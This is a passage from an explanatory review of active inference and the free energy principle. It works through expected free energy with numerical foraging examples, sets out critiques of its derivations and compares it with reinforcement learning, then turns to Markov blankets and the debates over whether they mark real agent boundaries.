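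Preferences and beliefs would merge again if agents learned both in the same way. In simulations that Sajid and colleagues published in 2021, agents came to prefer whatever they observed most often, so those that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti and eats it for the rest of its life. A person, by contrast, can learn to dislike a dish from one bite, however often the restaurant serves it. To reproduce this, a model needs to learn preferences from how good an outcome is for the agent, not from how common it is. Reinforcement learning has always done this using reward.

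## Expected free energy and planning

An agent with a preferred distribution over outcomes still has to choose between plans. It can't use variational free energy to rank them, because variational free energy applies only to observations the agent already has.

An agent's preferences have to enter into how it scores plans, because averaging free energy over the observations a plan would probably bring can favor predictable places. Suppose an animal can walk to a meadow, where smelling food has a probability of 0.5 under its model, or to bare rock, where the probability is 0.01. If it will infer the hidden state perfectly on arrival, its free energy there will equal its surprise, which averages 0.69 nats in the meadow and 0.06 on the rock. Minimizing this average would send it to the rock, which is the dark room problem again. If surprise is instead measured relative to a preferred distribution,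 in which smelling food has a probability of 0.9 and smelling nothing 0.1, it averages 1.20 nats in the meadow and 2.28 on the rock, so the animal goes to the meadow.

*Expected free energy*, which Friston and colleagues set out in 2015, scores a plan by how closely its expected outcomes match the agent's preferred ones and by how much the agent would learn.

### Two readings of one formula

Write π for a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and c(o) for the preferred probability of an outcome o. Before acting, the agent can predict hidden states, q(x | π), and observations, q(o | π). It can also work out what it would believe after each possible observation, q(x | o, π). For one future step, expected free energy is

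G(π) = the average under q(o, x | π) of [ ln q(x | π) − ln q(x | o, π) − ln c(o) ].

For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps. It usually chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−G).

The first two terms compare the agent's belief before the observation with its belief afterwards. Their average is minus the *expected information gain*, the KL divergence of the later belief from the earlier one, averaged over the observations that might occur. So

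G(π) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain).

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy as combining Bayesian decision theory, which is about how to pursue what one values, with optimal experimental design, which is about how to learn the most from an experiment.

Bayes' rule leads to the other reading. An observation raises the probability of a hidden state by the same factor as the hidden state raises the probability of the observation, so q(x | π) / q(x | o, π) = q(o | π) / p(o | x). Substituting this into the definition gives

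G(π) = D[ q(o | π) || c(o) ] + the average under q(x | π) of the entropy of p(o | x).

The divergence is the *risk*, which measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The average entropy is the *ambiguity*, which measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a street lamp, where one can see whether the keys are there.

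### The same outcomes, ranked differently

Suppose the animal still prefers smelling food with probability 0.9 and smelling nothing with probability 0.1. Plan A takes it to a bush where it always smells food. Plan B takes it to a bush where it smells food with probability 0.9. This second bush may be patchy, meaning that it has berries on nine days out of ten and the animal always smells them when they are there. Or it may be faint, meaning that it always has berries but the animal misses the smell on one visit in ten.

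| | Plan A | Plan B, patchy bush | Plan B, faint bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Expected log preference | −0.105 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.105 | 0 | 0.325 |

An animal that minimises expected free energy chooses plan B when the bush is patchy and plan A when it is faint, even though plan B leads to the same observations with the same probabilities in both cases. An animal that simply maximised expected log preference would choose plan A in both cases.

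Plan A loses to the patchy bush because it supplies food too reliably. The animal would smell food on every visit, but the preferred distribution is food on nine visits in ten, so the plan's risk is above zero. The other reading gives a more sympathetic explanation, that the animal learns whether there are berries today by going to the patchy bush. But the example ends with that trip, so the animal can't use this information. In standard decision theory, information has value only if it might improve a later choice.

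The ranking also depends on how strong the preference is. If the preferred probability of smelling food were above about 0.963, plan A would beat the patchy bush as well. Information gain and preference are both measured in nats, so a modeller who sets the preferred distribution also decides how much food the animal should give up for information.

Gershman writes expected free energy as the entropy of the predicted observations minus the information gain. In standard Bayesian accounts of information gathering, agents maximise information gain. He finds that minimising expected free energy is equivalent to this only if the posterior is exact and the plan fully determines the observations. Otherwise, minimising expected free energy favours observations that are both informative and predictable.

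### Matching a distribution or reaching a goal

Gottwald and Braun use a similar example to argue against expected free energy. They question why a planner should consider anything except the probabilities of the outcomes. They also object to treating a desired distribution as something to match. An early version of active inference scored plans by risk alone, and later versions added ambiguity.

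An agent can match a distribution by drawing a goal from it at random and then inferring which plan would most probably have led to that goal. One time in ten, this method, called Jeffrey's conditioning rule, gives the animal the goal of going hungry. The animal must then choose plan B, because plan A never leaves it hungry.

Drawing goals at random also ignores whether the agent can reach them. Suppose an animal's preferred distribution assigns probability 0.7 to a feast, 0.29 to a snack and 0.01 to nothing. Hunting brings a feast with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while foraging always brings a snack. By Jeffrey's rule, the animal hunts 71% of the time, and nearly always goes hungry when it does.

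*Control as inference*, a method from machine learning, avoids this by adding a yes-or-no variable for success. Better outcomes are more likely to count as a success. The agent supposes that it has succeeded and uses Bayes' rule to infer which action it took. If the probabilities of success are 0.7 for a feast, 0.29 for a snack and 0.01 for nothing, the animal hunts only 5.5% of the time, because the small chance of a feast now counts against hunting.

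The next table compares the methods on the two bushes under two assumptions. The animal starts with no inclination towards either plan, and it chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G) or, for expected utility, to the exponential of expected log preference.

| Method | Probability of plan A if B is patchy | Probability of plan A if B is faint |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.47 | 0.47 |
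| Control as inference | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Expected utility | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Expected free energy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Only expected free energy distinguishes between the bushes. It agrees with Jeffrey's rule when plan B has no ambiguity, and with expected utility when plan B offers no information.

Control as inference has its own weakness, which is optimism. Suppose a safe action leads to an outcome with a 0.4 probability of success, while a gamble is equally likely to lead to an outcome with a probability of 0.9 or one with a probability of 0.01. The gamble's average probability of success is 0.455, so an agent that supposes it has succeeded will infer that it probably gambled. But the gamble's expected log probability of success is much worse, at −2.36 against −0.92 for the safe action. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that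 this kind of inference can rely on lucky events that the agent's actions cannot bring about. They adopt a correction that other researchers published in 2024, an extra entropy term that turns the inference into ordinary maximisation of expected reward.

Gottwald and Braun also compared the methods in a grid world, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. With control as inference, the agent could settle on outcomes that were both achievable and desirable, and behaved much as it did with expected utility. Jeffrey's rule did worse, for the reason shown in the hunting example.

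### One quantity or two

Friston and Stephan's theory owes much of its appeal to the claim that perception and action reduce the same quantity. Gottwald and Braun argue that this is no longer true once expected free energy, G, is introduced. In ordinary variational inference, the agent fits its belief to a fixed target, the posterior. In the most common form of active inference, the target also contains a prior over actions, which is proportional to exp(−G). But G depends on the agent's beliefs about future states, so the target changes whenever those beliefs change.

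The earlier comparison with squared error shows why this matters. Suppose someone adjusts a number x to make (x − y)² small, where y is always 2x − 1. Taking y's dependence on x into account gives x = 1, where x and y are equal. But someone who starts at x = 1.1 and repeatedly sets x to the current value of y will get 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and so on, without ever settling.

Most active inference models leave out the dependence. They adjust beliefs about hidden states to minimise one free energy for each plan, then adjust the probabilities of the plans to minimise another. In their mathematical walkthrough, Millidge and colleagues also describe separate minimisations for perception and action. Gottwald and Braun stress that the models' designers imposed this separation and that variational inference doesn't require it. In their grid world, agents could behave very differently depending on whether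 the calculation included the dependence. So either the usual method approximates minimising a single free energy, or its users have to accept that there is more than one.

Many of the models that Gottwald and Braun examined also have a more practical fault. They use the mean-field approximation for successive states, which treats where the agent is now as independent of where it will be next. On a board where an agent can reach a square only from its neighbours, this removes most of the information needed for planning. Gottwald and Braun found that agents using this approximation could fail to head for a goal even on simple boards. The Bethe approximation avoids the problem by keeping the links between neighbouring steps.

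A different form of active inference multiplies the generative model by the preferred distribution and fits beliefs to the result. The target then stays fixed, and a single free energy covers both perception and action. But Gottwald and Braun show that this form is the same as control as inference, and it no longer specifically rewards gaining information.

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) try to treat planning as variational inference while preserving the agent's curiosity. They add "epistemic priors" to the generative model, which are extra factors that favour informative actions and states. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a complexity term. In their experiments, the resulting agents sought information. When actions had uncertain results, agents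 that chose each action based on their current state did better than agents that followed fixed plans.

However, the epistemic priors depend on the agent's own beliefs, so the target still changes as those beliefs change. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and rewrite the extra factors as entropy terms. Their planner starts from the variational free energy of a model with preferences, then adds the correction for optimism and further terms for ambiguity and information. In three grid worlds, it outperformed versions that lacked either the correction for optimism or the terms for information. The planner combines all these terms in one objective, but Nuijten and colleagues describe the choice of entropy terms as a modelling decision, and it does not follow from the variational free energy of the original model.

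### Where does expected free energy come from?

Friston's original argument for expected free energy goes roughly as follows. If all of an agent's states change so as to minimise free energy, then so do the states that determine its plans. The agent must therefore expect to follow plans that will minimise its free energy, or it would not be the kind of agent the theory describes. Since the future is uncertain, it must minimise expected free energy.

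Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that an agent might have to minimise free energy in the future, but deny that the quantity it would minimise is the expected free energy, G. They take the free energy that an agent would have after an observation, build preferences into the model and average over predicted observations. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, differs from expected free energy only in containing q(x | o, π), the belief after the observation, instead of q(x | π), the belief before it.

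That substitution reverses the role of information. If one splits the free energy of the future into complexity and accuracy, as with ordinary free energy, the complexity is the expected information gain, and it counts against a plan. Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising this quantity would explore as little as possible. The penalty depends on how preferences enter the model. In the example of the bushes, where preferences concern only outcomes and inference is exact, the free energy of the future is minus the expected log preference, which is 0.105 for plan A and 0.325 for plan B at either bush, so information gain does not affect a plan's score. In both cases, subtracting the information gain gives expected free energy, so the curiosity that Friston presents as a consequence of minimising free energy is built into the definition.

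The subtraction also means that expected free energy, unlike F, is not an upper bound on surprise. With exact inference, G is never above the expected surprise relative to preferences. For example, the patchy bush has a G of 0 and an expected surprise of 0.325.

As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence of the agent's predicted future from its desired future. It rewards information and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives, so one quantity could serve for both perception and planning. It equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, so only the risk remains for the two bushes, which is 0.105 for plan A and 0 for plan B, whether the bush is patchy or faint. The ranking no longer depends on the source of the uncertainty, but the animal still turns down a certain meal. In *Active Inference: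 Demystified and Compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) reply that they keep the ambiguity term because active inference is about curious agents. This is a reason to want the term, but it does not derive the term from the free energy principle.

Researchers who use expected free energy (G) have not settled on its definition. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compare versions in which preferences concern observations with versions in which they concern hidden states. If G is defined as risk over observations plus ambiguity, each of the four common formulas either equals it or is an upper bound on it, but nobody has rigorously justified that definition. Defining G as risk over states plus ambiguity can be justified by assuming that the agent eventually reaches its preferred states, but only two of the formulas follow from that definition.

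Preferences over observations can also be impossible to translate into preferences over states. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and a sensor that identifies each correctly 60% of the time. Suppose the agent prefers to receive one of the readings with probability 0.8. Even if the world were always in the matching state, that reading would occur only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferred state probabilities gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. The agent can still plan using its preferences over observations alone.

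### A derivation from physics

Friston and colleagues regard expected free energy as "a fairly universal objective function" for the most likely paths of systems that act. Da Costa and colleagues give a short, related derivation. They assume that an agent and its environment evolve together as a random process, and that the possible histories can be listed one by one. They also assume that the agent is "precise", which means that a detailed enough history of the outside world determines everything the agent senses and does. They argue that this holds for people because people are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

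The derivation starts with minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent will take a course of action a, given its past. The rules of probability expand this into four terms. One concerns what the agent senses given the external history, and another what it does given that history and its sensations. For a precise agent both are certain, so both terms are zero. The other two terms give the average of ln p(x | a) − ln p(x, o), where x is now the whole external history and everything is conditional on the agent's past. Da Costa and colleagues interpret p(x, o | a) as the agent's predictions and p(x, o) as its preferences, which makes this average an expected free energy. Courses of action with lower expected free energy are more probable.

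The mathematics is correct, but the argument depends heavily on calling p(x, o) the agent's "preferences". In the derivation, p(x, o) is the probability of what will happen when one doesn't know which action the agent will take. Suppose a commuter goes by train on 80% of days and drives on the rest. Her expected free energy is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 for the train and 1.61 for driving, even if she hates trains and uses them only because her car keeps breaking down. The result holds for any behaviour, so it can't show that agents pursue what they want. Da Costa and colleagues count this generality as a strength, since one can redescribe any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions as an active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences.

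The assumption of precision also removes the ambiguity term. If the external history determines what the agent senses, then the entropy of observations given that history is zero, and expected free energy equals the risk. The derivation therefore does not cover the faint bush, where the animal sometimes misses the smell of berries that are there. A coarser description of the world could make sensing uncertain again, but then the proof that the two terms vanish would no longer apply.

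Champion and colleagues report a similar problem with a derivation that Friston and colleagues published in 2023. That derivation holds for systems with almost no random fluctuations, in which ambiguity is negligible by definition. Friston and colleagues still include the ambiguity term in applications so that simulated agents will seek out unambiguous situations. Neither derivation therefore explains why an agent with unreliable senses should give ambiguity and risk equal weight.

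### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the advantages of active inference with a T-shaped maze. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each step an agent spends there, and the other takes away $1,000. A cue at the bottom shows which arm pays. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. An active inference agent reads the cue and then collects $1,000. For a reward-maximising agent, they say, every first move has an expected reward of zero, so it moves at random and wastes a quarter of its first moves by staying put.

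This holds only if the reward maximiser looks one move ahead. Over both moves, reading the cue is worth $1,000, trying an arm is worth $1,000 on average, and staying in the middle is worth nothing. An agent that maximised its total expected reward would therefore never stay in the middle. It would be indifferent between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, whereas the active inference agent takes the certain $1,000. Da Costa and colleagues accept that a reward maximiser would also take the certain $1,000 if staying in the middle cost it $1 and the loss counted as $1,001, but they object that such numbers are arbitrary. They present risk aversion as a general feature of expected free energy. The patchy bush is a counterexample, because there the agent gives up certain food for an option that might yield none.

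Nuijten and de Vries (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*. Their agent knew which observations earned a reward but had to learn from scratch how its environment worked. It faced four control problems with sparse rewards: swinging up a pendulum, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-jointed arm, and swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart. By its tenth attempt, it kept the pendulum upright 75% of the time, the tip of the arm above the target height 21% of the time, and the pole upright 89% of the time. All three figures were higher than those of the reinforcement learning methods SAC, MBPO and PETS, even when PETS received an exploration bonus tuned to each problem. Without the information terms in expected free energy, the same agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth attempt on the pendulum, the car and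 the arm, although random movements sometimes reached it.

This is good evidence that curiosity about one's own model helps when rewards are rare, but much weaker evidence for the disputed parts of expected free energy. In the agent's model, sensory noise is the same everywhere, so ambiguity is the same for every plan and cannot affect the choice. The agent therefore chooses plans by expected reward plus the information it expects to gain about its model. One of the two information terms, for how actions change the hidden state, does not appear in the usual formula.

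Nuijten and de Vries also acknowledge that the scale of the preferences acts as an exploration weight. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the choice of plan as halving the value of information. This weakens Da Costa and colleagues' claim that active inference removes the need for ad hoc bonuses. However, one scale worked for all four problems, whereas the best bonus for PETS changed from problem to problem. On the three problems where Nuijten and de Vries varied the scale, the agent still succeeded with a tenth of it.

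The kind of information matters as well. An animal that visits the patchy bush every day learns whether it has berries that day, so it keeps gaining information even after it knows that there are berries on nine days in ten. A curious agent might likewise watch random noise on a television forever. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) separates information about the current state from information about the world's fixed rules. It keeps only information about the rules, which runs out as the agent learns them, and adds a penalty for unpredictable changes, which the standard formula doesn't include. The resulting agent has no preferences, so it explores what it doesn't understand and then settles where events are predictable. At the patchy bush, it would lose interest once it had learned how often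 the berries appear.

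## Markov blankets as the boundary of an agent

Every example so far has assumed where the animal ends and the world begins, with food outside and beliefs inside. A principle about anything that persists needs a general way to draw this line. Since about 2012, Friston has drawn it with a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent.

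### Pearl's burglar alarm and Friston's cell

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to work out which variables one needs to infer another. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain them with a version of Pearl's example. A house alarm responds to power surges and to movement, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat might cause. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it. John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

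Suppose we draw an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The Markov blanket of a variable then consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For John's call, the blanket is the alarm and the tinnitus. An owner who knows about both learns nothing more about whether John will phone by hearing from Gloria. For movement, the blanket is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge has nothing to do with movement, but it would explain why the alarm went off, and so make movement less likely. In symbols, a blanket b separates internal states μ from external states x if

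p(μ, x | b) = p(μ | b) p(x | b).

In 2013, Friston applied the idea to physical systems. He divided the blanket into sensory states, which respond to the outside, and active states, which respond to the inside. The table shows the resulting partition for a living cell.

| States | In a cell | Their changes can depend directly on |
|---|---|---|
| External, x | Nutrients in the surrounding fluid | x, o, a |
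| Sensory, o | Receptors on the surface | x, o, a |
| Active, a | Pumps in the membrane | o, a, μ |
| Internal, μ | Chemical reactions inside | o, a, μ |

The partition depends on which states influence which, so it need not follow the anatomy. Many bacteria, for instance, have enzymes that adjust how sensitive their receptors are. The enzymes are inside the cell, but the partition doesn't allow internal states to directly influence sensory ones, so a modeller has to count the enzymes as active states.

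Friston illustrated the partition with a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that exert forces on each other at short range. He prevented a third of them from exerting electrochemical forces on the rest. Once the particles had formed a clump, he took the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket, which surrounded them like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles interact mainly with their neighbours. They also question why Friston chose eight internal particles and why he counted only electrochemical influences when the particles also push each other mechanically. Different choices could have put the boundary elsewhere.

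### Direct influence and statistical independence

The table describes which states directly influence which, whereas Pearl's definition concerns whether the inside and outside are independent given the blanket. Friston's theory originally required this independence in the steady-state density, the unchanging distribution that a system's random dynamics settle into. Early papers assumed that the right pattern of influence would guarantee it, as it does in Pearl's networks, where the arrows never form a loop. In systems that change over time, that pattern often doesn't guarantee independence.

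Suppose two leaky buckets stand in the same rain, and only the rain links them. The rain plays the role of the blanket, but knowing how hard it is raining now does not make the buckets' water levels independent. If the rain has just stopped and one bucket is full, it must have rained recently, so the other is probably full too. Both levels depend on earlier rain, which the blanket's present state does not include.

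In a linear version, the rain and the two levels drift back to their averages at the same rate, and random disturbances of equal strength affect all three. The rain raises each level with strength c. Given the current rain, the correlation between the levels is c² / (4 + c²). This is 0.2 if c is 1 and 0.0025 if c is 0.1, so the system nearly satisfies Pearl's definition when the rain's influence is weak.

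Some systems have an exact Markov blanket. One example is three weights in a row, joined by two springs and jostled by warm air, with the middle weight as the blanket. At thermal equilibrium, the probability of an arrangement follows the Boltzmann distribution. The energy of the arrangement is the sum of the energies of the two springs, so for any given position of the middle weight, the probability splits into one factor for each outer weight, which makes the outer weights independent. This argument assumes equilibrium, and organisms are far from equilibrium.

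Conditioning on the blanket's whole history can also restore independence. Someone who knew how hard it had rained at every moment would learn nothing about one bucket from the other. Some recent versions of the free energy principle therefore define blankets over histories, called paths. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, adopt this approach and accept that systems with the right pattern of influence do not generally have a blanket at steady state. Even with paths, no single blanket variable may respond to both sides. If it did, its history would link them, just as the sound of the alarm links burglars to power surges. Friston's division of the blanket into sensory and active states rules this out.

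### How common are blankets?

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines some of the simplest systems to which Friston's theory should apply. In these linear stochastic systems, each variable drifts back towards a resting value while noise disturbs it and other variables push it up or down in proportion to their own values. The steady state is Gaussian, so the inverse of the covariance matrix has a zero wherever two variables are independent given all the others. Aguilera and colleagues assumed weak influences and equal noise, and calculated the inverse matrix's entry for external and internal states as a series in the strength of the influences.

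The leading term is zero, which agrees with the near-independence of the buckets when c is small. The next term usually isn't. With one variable of each kind, it vanishes only if

(effect of o on x) × (effect of o on μ) + (effect of a on x) × (effect of a on μ) = 0.

If the sensory state affects the outside with strength 0.1 and the inside with strength 0.2, the two effects of the active state must multiply to exactly −0.02 for the term to vanish. Strengths drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of matching exactly. The term does vanish in a one-way loop, where influence runs from the outside to the sensory state, then to the inside, the active state and back to the outside, because both products are zero. For stronger influences, even such loops generally fail to produce a blanket.

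Friston's argument that internal states encode beliefs about external ones also requires that there be no *solenoidal* coupling across the boundary. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates among equally probable states, like a walker who goes round a hill without climbing it. One-way loops produce this kind of flow. Aguilera and colleagues found that excluding it requires the influences between different groups of states to be symmetric. But the partition does not let external states directly influence active states, so by symmetry active states could not directly influence external states either, and an animal could affect the world only through its sense organs. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the theory's conditions hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters", and that the theory excludes many structures common in biology.

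Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr had already narrowed the claim in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), in response to counterexamples from Martin Biehl and colleagues. They explained that the principle applies only to blankets that emerge from sparse coupling, meaning that no state is influenced by all the others, and that early versions had not made this explicit. The restriction answers the counterexamples but leaves open how many real systems meet it.

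Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, argued that large systems may often meet the Markov blanket condition. They derived exactly when this happens for systems with a Gaussian steady state and the pattern of influence that Friston assumes. In the linear case, each sensory variable's solenoidal coupling to an external variable is multiplied by its statistical dependence on an internal variable. The sum of these products over all sensory variables must be zero for every pair of external and internal variables. If variables interact only with their neighbours, most of these couplings and dependences are zero, and in a large system both will rarely be non-zero for the same sensory variable.

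For example, suppose each list has three non-zero entries in random positions. With ten sensory variables, the chance that none coincide is 29%, and with 1,000 it is 99.1%. But the number of pairs also grows. With 1,000 external and 1,000 internal variables, there are a million pairs, and about 9,000 of them would still violate the condition. The system comes close to having a blanket in Pearl's sense but doesn't have one. Real interactions are not random either, and Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that researchers still have to check whether realistic systems are local enough for the argument to hold.

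Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, describes "soft blankets" that do not completely seal a system off. He cites Dalton Sakthivadivel's proof that an index, which is zero for a perfect blanket, tends to zero as systems grow. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones. However, the index could be close to zero even if a few strong links cross the boundary, and those links might be the ones that matter to an agent.

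In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López, Heins and colleagues (2022) tested two nonlinear systems, each with six variables and no direct influence between inside and outside. They measured *conditional mutual information*, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of inside and outside, given the blanket, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero only if there is a blanket.

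One system was a pair of Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, joined through one variable on each side. Friston and colleagues had found a blanket in a Gaussian approximation of the pair's distribution, and they claimed one only for that approximation. A Gaussian captures only linear dependence, so it can miss other links between inside and outside. Aguilera and colleagues instead estimated the distribution from ten million simulated trajectories and found that there was no blanket. As a check, they applied the same method to two unconnected Lorenz systems, and the conditional mutual information was near zero, as it should be.

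The other system was a version of the Ising model with only six magnets, or spins, so the researchers could calculate its distribution exactly. When the spins influenced one another symmetrically, the network settled into equilibrium and had a perfect blanket. When the influences were random and asymmetric, it generally had no perfect blanket, and the dependence between inside and outside tended to increase with distance from equilibrium. This pattern held across 10,000 random networks.

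Neither result contradicts a theorem about large systems, and Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that six is a small number of variables. But models of agents also often have only a few variables, such as an animal's position, its temperature and its belief about where food is. An animal made of trillions of molecules may have an almost perfect blanket at the molecular scale and still have none in a psychologist's description of it.

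### Too few blankets or too many?

In "The Markov blanket trick" (2021), Vicente Raja and colleagues argued that the free energy principle does not apply to everything. In Ramstead's summary, they argue that the principle can describe only systems that have a Markov blanket, and that some interesting systems have none. Ramstead accepts the logic but denies that such systems exist, citing the results about large systems. Raja and colleagues also object that a division into "internal" and "external" does not fit every relation. Ramstead replies that calling something "external" means only that internal states track it. For example, the condition of an animal's stomach can be external to its brain.

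This reply keeps the principle general but makes a blanket less useful for picking out agents. If nearly every large system has blankets, finding one does not show that we have found an agent, or even an object. Beck and Ramstead note that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. The partition is also symmetric, because the table still holds if we swap internal states with external ones and sensory states with active ones. The world outside an animal therefore has the same blanket as the animal.

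### In the model or in the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues object instead to the assumption that a blanket in a model is a boundary in the world. They compare blankets in Pearl's sense to the contour lines on a map, which help us read the map but do not exist on the ground. Friston and many others treat blankets as real features of the world, like the mountains. Jakob Hohwy, for example, has used the Markov blanket to define where the mind ends, and other philosophers have used it to define the boundaries of organisms and even societies. Bruineberg and colleagues call such boundaries "Friston blankets", to distinguish them from "Pearl blankets". They accept using Pearl blankets to simplify inference, either in a scientist's model of an animal or in the animal's model of its surroundings.

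They use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the problem. A doctor taps a patient below the knee with a hammer, and neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. The patient's brain can also command these neurons to move the leg. In a simple diagram, the hammer and the command are both direct causes of the neurons' activity. By Pearl's rule, the hammer then belongs to the blanket of the command, for the same reason that the power surge belongs to the blanket of movement, and so it would be part of the patient's boundary.

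The blanket depends on how detailed the diagram is, and scientists choose the detail to suit their question. Adding the tendon and the nerve signal that come between the hammer and the spinal cord would remove the hammer from the blanket, but one can keep adding steps until the boundary lies at the last synapse or the last ion channel. Anyone who wants to use blankets to find an agent's real boundary needs an independent reason to prefer one diagram, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that nobody has supplied one. They also consider the suggestion that the real boundaries are those around systems that minimise free energy. This does not rule out much, since Bruineberg and two colleagues had already described a Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, as minimising free energy.

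Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that inferring real boundaries from convenient models is dangerous, but they see a continuum between the two interpretations. That seems right for some cases. A cell membrane, for example, is more than a convention, because a cell dies if its membrane is badly torn. But biologists established this by damaging membranes, and calculating conditional independence could not have replaced those experiments.

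*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". An agent has to represent its own boundary as well as the world to work out the consequences of its actions. Such a boundary could matter a great deal to the agent and still be part of a model. *There is no "inference within a model"* is more sceptical than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle the debate between internalists, who confine the mind to what is inside the agent, and externalists, who do not.

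### A rock, a candle flame and a cell

A Markov blanket alone can hardly be what makes something an agent, because a rock fits the definition in some respects better than an animal does. A rock's atoms interact mostly with their neighbours, the forces between them are mutual, and the rock is close to equilibrium with its surroundings. A layer of atoms at the surface is therefore nearly a Markov blanket for the atoms within, and so is a layer drawn anywhere inside the rock, such as around its left half. Beck and Ramstead describe a rigid body as having no internal states of its own and a boundary that keeps its shape but can move.

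Critics have often used the candle flame as a counterexample, because gas flows through it constantly. If the variables describe individual molecules, the ones that surround the flame at one moment will soon have burned or drifted away. If they instead describe the temperature and concentration of gases at fixed points in space, a steady flame in still air might have a blanket made up of the points around it, but a draught would move the flame away from those points. Whether the flame has a lasting boundary depends partly on which variables we choose.

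A living cell has a visible membrane, but the same problem arises, though more slowly. Sugar from outside passes through the membrane and becomes part of the cell, and the cell also replaces the membrane's own molecules. A blanket made of particular molecules would gradually scatter, but one made of roles, such as receptor and pump, could last as long as the cell if the theory allowed different molecules to fill each role at different times.

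### Boundaries that move

Beck and Ramstead propose an algorithm that labels every small element of a system as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change from one moment to the next, but an element cannot move between the object and the environment without first joining the boundary. A few large-scale variables summarise what the object is doing, and others do the same for the boundary and the environment. The object's variables and the environment's can influence each other only through the boundary's variables.

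The algorithm alternates between labelling the elements and estimating the large-scale variables. It looks for the simplest account that fits the data, as judged by the evidence lower bound, which is the negative of the variational free energy. This free energy is a property of the researcher's model, whether or not the object minimises any free energy of its own.

Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An earlier method with fixed boundaries always picked out an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only briefly, during collisions. The next most common labelling made the still balls the boundary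 between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both labellings make sense to a human observer, but they put different boundaries in the same system.

The test closest to the candle flame was a burning fuse. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 burns and recorded the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 points along the fuse. In its highest-scoring solution, the algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object, with a boundary at its front and back edges, and followed it along the fuse. In one burn the flame went out, and the object disappeared. Some lower-scoring solutions instead labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object. Oddly, the variables for the flame mainly tracked the heat it released, and the variables for the environment tracked its position better.

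The algorithm also labelled a single Lorenz system, whose state is one point that circles two regions in turn. The point was labelled "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between. These labels distinguish phases of behaviour, and the boundary does not enclose a separate thing. For a simulated cell, the algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: the initial disorder, two forms of the membrane and two forms of the nucleus. When the membrane grew whip-like extensions, the algorithm gave it a new label instead of identifying it as the same object with a new shape.

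The modeller still has to make many choices, such as what to measure, how many objects to allow and how many variables each object gets. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the highest score. They assumed that large-scale dynamics are linear and that labels change independently of what the object and its boundary are doing. They warn that these simplifications make the algorithm unreliable for prediction. More fundamentally, they say that choosing among the enormous number of possible blankets requires a principle from outside the free energy principle. They use parsimony, a preference for the simplest description of the whole system.

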